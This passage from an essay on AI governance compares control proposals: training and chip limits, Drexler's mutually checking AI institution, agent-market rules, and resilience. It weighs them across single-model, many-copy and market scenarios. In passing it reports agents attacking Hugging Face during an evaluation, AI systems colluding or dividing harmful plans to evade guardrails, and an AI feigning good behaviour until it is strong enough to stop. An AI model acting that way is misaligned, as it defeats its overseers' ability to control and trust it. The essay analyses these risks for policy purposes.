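More computation at run time can also make a model more capable without further training, as it did for OpenAI's specialised programming model at the informatics olympiad. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this trend weakens their proposed agreement, which focuses on preventing large training runs. They think it would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that the technical situation could get worse if governments delayed.

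One reply is that a threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. The EU rule is more flexible than a fixed ban. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk. But the rule still applies to individual models, so a dangerous combination of ordinary models would be hard to bring under it.

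Another reply comes from the experiments on teams of agents, in which Tran and Kiela found that a single agent usually did at least as well as a team with the same budget of thinking tokens. If that holds for larger groups, people can't easily make up for a weaker model by running more copies of it, and a limit on training would restrict the most dangerous abilities. The finding would be less reassuring for work that splits easily into parts, such as searching millions of lines of code for security flaws, because extra copies are most useful there.

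Regulators could instead count all the chips an operator uses, whatever models run on them. The draft treaty comes closest to this, and its rule on clusters would apply to cases A and B. Case C could still fall outside the rule if each firm ran its service on its own small cluster, unless inspectors could show that the firms' chips were working together. A rule on chips also affects far more people than a rule on models. A hospital that only wanted to run an old diagnostic model on 20 H100s would have to do so in a facility open to international inspectors.

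## Which control proposals fit a world of many systems?

Limits on models and chips can fail to cover what AI systems achieve together. Some proposals therefore focus on how the systems interact with one another and with people. Others leave AI development largely alone and try to make the rest of society harder to damage.

### An institution made of AI systems

Eric Drexler would organise AI the way people already organise large projects. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he points out that spacecraft reach the Moon although nobody understands every part of the work. Under his scheme, AI systems would plan, carry out and review the work, and people would choose the plan.

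Suppose a coastal city wants protection from floods:

1. The council sets the task, with a budget of $2 billion and a deadline for plans.
2. Three AI systems from different developers each propose a plan and criticise the other two. One suggests a sea wall, another restoring the marshes, and the third moving two neighbourhoods to higher ground. One of the critics finds that the wall would push water towards the next town.
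3. The councillors choose, while other AI systems explain the costs and risks. They pick the marshes and a shorter wall.
4. Specialised systems carry out the plan in pieces. One designs the wall, another buys materials and a third schedules the builders. Each has its own budget and deadline, and the purchasing system has no authority to change the design.
5. Separate systems compare the work with the plan. They report that the ground is softer than expected, and the council revises the plan.

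None of these systems has an open-ended goal that more money or power would help it achieve. Drexler argues that they would also have no reason to resist correction, because the plan already provides for revisions.

Every system in the project could be superhuman at its job. In Drexler's scheme, safety comes from the way the systems check each other, so the reviewers can be as capable as the systems they review. If safety depended on trusting each system, the city might have to settle for weaker ones that it understood better.

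### Shared mistakes and missing people

Drexler relies on opposing jobs, different training and limited communication to stop the parts from colluding against the city. Different training also makes shared mistakes less likely. If three reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in the wall, all three miss it 0.1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they are copies with the same blind spot.

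Choosing reviewers with different training can mean accepting weaker ones, though. If one developer's model is much better than the rest, the city can have either three excellent reviewers with the same blind spots or a mixture in which some reviewers may not understand the best model's plans. The scheme is therefore safest when several developers have models of about the same standard.

Organisations may also stop involving people in decisions. Richard Ngo predicted that companies would remove anyone who slowed the services down. Drexler's scheme reduces that pressure, because people choose between plans and don't have to approve every action. This suits a city that can spend a month choosing a flood plan, but it works less well for a company that may have only seconds to respond to an automated attack.

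Drexler doesn't explain what would keep people in charge in such cases. He also says that AI can be more stable and transparent than humans in every role, because humans have personal ambitions. That sounds like a reason to let AI choose the plan too. A law could require a person to make certain decisions, but the person might approve whatever the AI advisers recommended.

Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure, and here Drexler does have an answer. He expects AI to make the world so much richer that fighting over shares makes little sense. Suppose two countries each hold half of the world's resources, and AI could multiply the total a thousandfold. Drexler assumes that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same amount. Compared with today, an equal share of the growth is then worth

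ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9,

while seizing 90% of the enlarged total is worth

ln 1,800 ≈ 7.5.

If a failed attempt at dominance destroyed the growth and left the country where it started, the attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 92%. If failure also meant a ruinous war, it would need an even higher chance.

Drexler accepts that governments may care more about safety from a rival than about wealth. He therefore also proposes agreements that let rivals verify particular facts without exposing other secrets, and defences large enough to make attacking pointless. He thinks governments could adopt this strategy late, once their existing policies were visibly failing, if analysts had prepared it in advance. That seems optimistic if one country's lead can become decisive within months.

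### Rules for a market of agents

The institution in Drexler's city is designed in advance. *Distributional AGI Safety* is more concerned with groups of agents that nobody designed. The reason it gives is that general ability may appear in such a group before any single system has it. The paper proposes four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, oversight of the whole group, and outside regulation. Together, the layers provide strong protection only if they fail for different reasons.

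The first market rules govern agents' access to the human economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes agent markets by whether somebody designed them and by how freely they connect to that economy. Riskier industries might require agents to prove themselves in a sealed market first. But a sealed market earns nothing, because its agents can't do real work such as booking a traveller's hotel room. *Distributional AGI Safety* favours a middle course, in which agents reach the outside world only through approved channels and people check consequential actions.

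A hospital group could buy its medicines through such a market, with agents from fifty firms competing for the orders:

- Every agent has a registered identity that links it to a legal owner. So does any agent that it creates.
- An agent that registers as a buyer can see the stock of medicines but not the patients' records.
- Agents with a good reputation get more important work. An agent that breaks the rules quickly loses its access.
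- Before a high-stakes job, an agent has to put down a deposit. It loses the money if an independent reviewer finds malice or negligence.
- If trading becomes dangerously unstable, the market slows down or stops automatically, as stock exchanges do.

A deposit of *B* makes cheating unprofitable if

*q* × *B* > *g*,

where *g* is the gain from cheating and *q* is the chance of getting caught. If an agent could gain $2,000 by substituting a cheaper drug, and reviewers catch one such case in twenty, the deposit has to exceed $40,000. This works on agents that pursue profit. It would do little to stop an agent with some other goal for which the deposit was a small price, and no deposit could cover the damage from a pandemic.

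Safety also costs money. Suppose a carefully tested agent charges $1.20 to place an order and an untested one charges $1.00. Buyers who can't tell them apart will choose the cheaper one, and the careful firms will lose business. The paper suggests safety certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but acknowledges that it isn't always possible to estimate a complex task's risks in advance.

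Agents that each seem harmless can still produce a bad result together. Pricing programs, for example, can learn to keep prices high without communicating. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore proposes that several independent bodies, with trained human staff, watch the group as well as its members and intervene if necessary. Warning signs would include a group regularly doing work across many fields that none of its members could do alone, or gathering an unusual share of the market's computing power. General ability might build up gradually, so the overseers would have to follow trends instead of waiting for a single moment when it appears.

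If a group of agents causes harm, a court has to decide who pays. The paper takes company law as a model, because it can hold a firm responsible without settling which employee was at fault. But unlike a firm, a loose group of agents from fifty firms has no assets of its own. Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover the worst.

The paper argues that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can set rules for visible transactions instead of trying to align one opaque mind. This is plausible for case C, the market of specialised services. In case B, however, a company could run its million copies of one model inside its own data centre and never enter the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 all belonged to OpenAI, which was evaluating them at the time.

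Even in case C, there may be too many transactions for people to check, and a capable group might manipulate the people who check them. The market also needs a central authority to keep the register and halt trading. A powerful company or a group of agents that captured this authority could disable the safeguards or turn them against everyone else. Many of the safeguards still need development, and the paper warns that cheap, easily connected agents could spread faster than the protections.

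### Preparing for harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect many people and organizations to have powerful AI. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend making society resilient, which means taking steps before harm occurs that will limit the damage when it does.

A company can't rely on every AI model to refuse to write fraudulent email, but it can filter its incoming mail, block malicious websites and train its staff. Those defences work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

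Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups:

| Aim | Examples | Effect if superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Build knowledge and skills | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Still useful |
| Prepare for particular dangers | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
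| Spread AI and control over it | Open-weight models, competition, several regulators instead of one | Might make the superintelligence harder to control |

They would pursue the last group cautiously and change course if AI developed differently from what they expect.

They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open-weight models. If thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies depended on the same few approved models, one flaw could expose them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would be able to study the models. If the weights leaked anyway, a society that had relied on keeping them secret would have few other defences.

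Narayanan and Kapoor also think that fear of misuse can lead developers to give AI more power. A developer that distrusts its users may let the AI make safety decisions by itself and give it access to private data so it can judge what people intend. This added autonomy and access would make the AI more dangerous if it ever became superintelligent. The objection applies more to attempts to build superintelligent systems safely under central control than to a ban on building them.

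In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan discussed the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but they see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI. Supporters of a treaty would point to the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. Kapoor and Narayanan call American export controls on chips a modest measure, but think that such controls do much less to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The chip bottleneck matters for training a new leading model or running a million copies of one, but it matters little to somebody who wants to run a single small model from the internet.

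### What changed in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise some of their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as cybersecurity. The first admission is the most damaging, because the 2025 essay relied partly on commercial incentives to keep badly controlled AI out of use.

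They now want the law to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do. They also call for more research on controlling agents, tools that make the known methods easier to use, and standards for how AI companies run themselves. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that extra money from companies would currently do more good if spent on control than on alignment.

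They say the incidents also support part of their original argument, because people noticed the misbehaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. This is good evidence that some dangers give early warning, but it can't show that all of them will, since an AI that successfully hid its aims would not produce an incident to study.

In November, Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation called STABL with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks, and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is moving faster than the ability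 to guard against the risks. This supports the case for resilience and the concern that it is neglected, but it fits badly with the 2025 essay's prediction that AI would spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

### If one system pulls ahead

People who expect a single dominant system think resilience will work only for a while. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and will then become capable enough to overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. For example, mail filters that stop today's fraudsters might not stop an AI that understood the filters and the staff better than the company did.

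Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as self-improving AI. But he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The two camps set out what they share in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Both regard AI as a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. They also agree that alignment should not be the only defence, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems.

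Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about how long the other defences will last. They think strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory alone, because it would need long experience of the real world, which would leave time to adapt. *AI 2027* predicts that every form of control except alignment will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's single-prompt results of October 2026 already make that doubtful for mathematics. So the period in which both sides would recommend the same policies may be shorter than they assumed.

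Some resilience measures appeal even to people who reject the reasoning behind them. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but says the policy conclusions drawn from it may be correct. Its reason is that slowing down defensive AI would be especially dangerous if AI is abnormal and adversaries are using it to improve their attacks.

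### The proposals in all three cases

The table applies the main proposals to case A, the single model that outdoes every expert, as well as to cases B and C.

| Proposal | Case A: one model that outdoes every expert | Case B: a million expert-level copies | Case C: a market of specialised services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Works if inspectors can find every large run | Misses copies of an existing model, unless it also limits chips | Misses services that each stay below the limit |
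| Legal duties above a training threshold | Apply | Apply to the model, however many copies run | Miss the smaller services |
| Threat of sabotage | Works if rivals can see the project | Rivals may mistake ordinary use for a threat | Has no single target |
| AI guardrail that blocks harmful actions | Works if it understands the model's actions | May miss a plan that the copies divide up | May miss a plan spread over several firms |
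| Drexler's institution | Reviewers are weaker than the model or share its flaws | Works if the reviewers are different models | Fits well if people keep the final choice |
| Rules for agent markets | The model has no equals to compete with | Miss copies that work inside one company | Fit well if agents have to join the market |
| Resilience | Helps until the model can overcome the defences | Helps, but every copy may have the same flaw | Fits well, except against a slow loss of human influence |

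The first four proposals depend on finding a large training run, a visible project or a harmful action, and cases B and C may involve none of these.

Case A is hard for the newer proposals because they depend on rough equality among systems. A critic can expose a bad plan only if it understands the plan. Competition restrains an agent only if customers can go elsewhere, and defenders need tools about as good as the attacker's. If one model is far better than everything else, none of these conditions holds. The owner could still limit the model's budget and authority, as Drexler recommends for systems that carry out plans, but people might come to follow its advice on everything.

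The two kinds of proposal can also conflict, and a government that doesn't know which case is coming can't fully avoid this. Open-weight models give defenders in case C better tools and more choice of supplier, but if one turned out to be the last step before case A, nobody could recall it. Strict licensing would make case A easier to watch, but the firms in case C would then depend on a few approved suppliers.

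### Measures that help in every case

Some measures don't require a government to know. Both sides in the Asterisk exchange support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, detailed safety reports from developers, and more technical expertise in government. Incident reporting, outside testing and better security would each do some good in all three cases:

- **Incident reporting** could reveal a single model's bad habits while it is still weak. It could also show how copies coordinate without permission, or bring together small failures at several firms that none of them would have connected.
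- **Outside testing** gives regulators a view of a model that doesn't depend on its developer's word. Testers can examine teams of agents and combinations of services as well as single models.
- **Security** makes it harder to steal a powerful model or to attack a power station, whether the attacker is one AI, a million copies or a criminal with rented services.

These measures still leave large gaps. Reports depend on companies' honesty, and they arrive after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first serious failure is irreversible. Both sides in the exchange warn that very rapid, secret progress could be catastrophic, and they want information about capabilities and safety incidents to reach the public quickly.

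Testing can't rule out that an AI is only behaving well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Testers also can't try every combination of services, since 100 services form 161,700 possible groups of three, and each service may change from month to month. Security keeps out thieves and intruders, but it doesn't restrain a company or government that uses its own AI to take power.

None of the three measures would catch the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it could happen without an accident, failed test or break-in. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have made clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophes. Their proposals to protect the press and labour markets come closest to addressing this loss of influence. Those policies would help people use the influence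 they have, but would not give firms and governments a reason to keep relying on people once AI could do the work.
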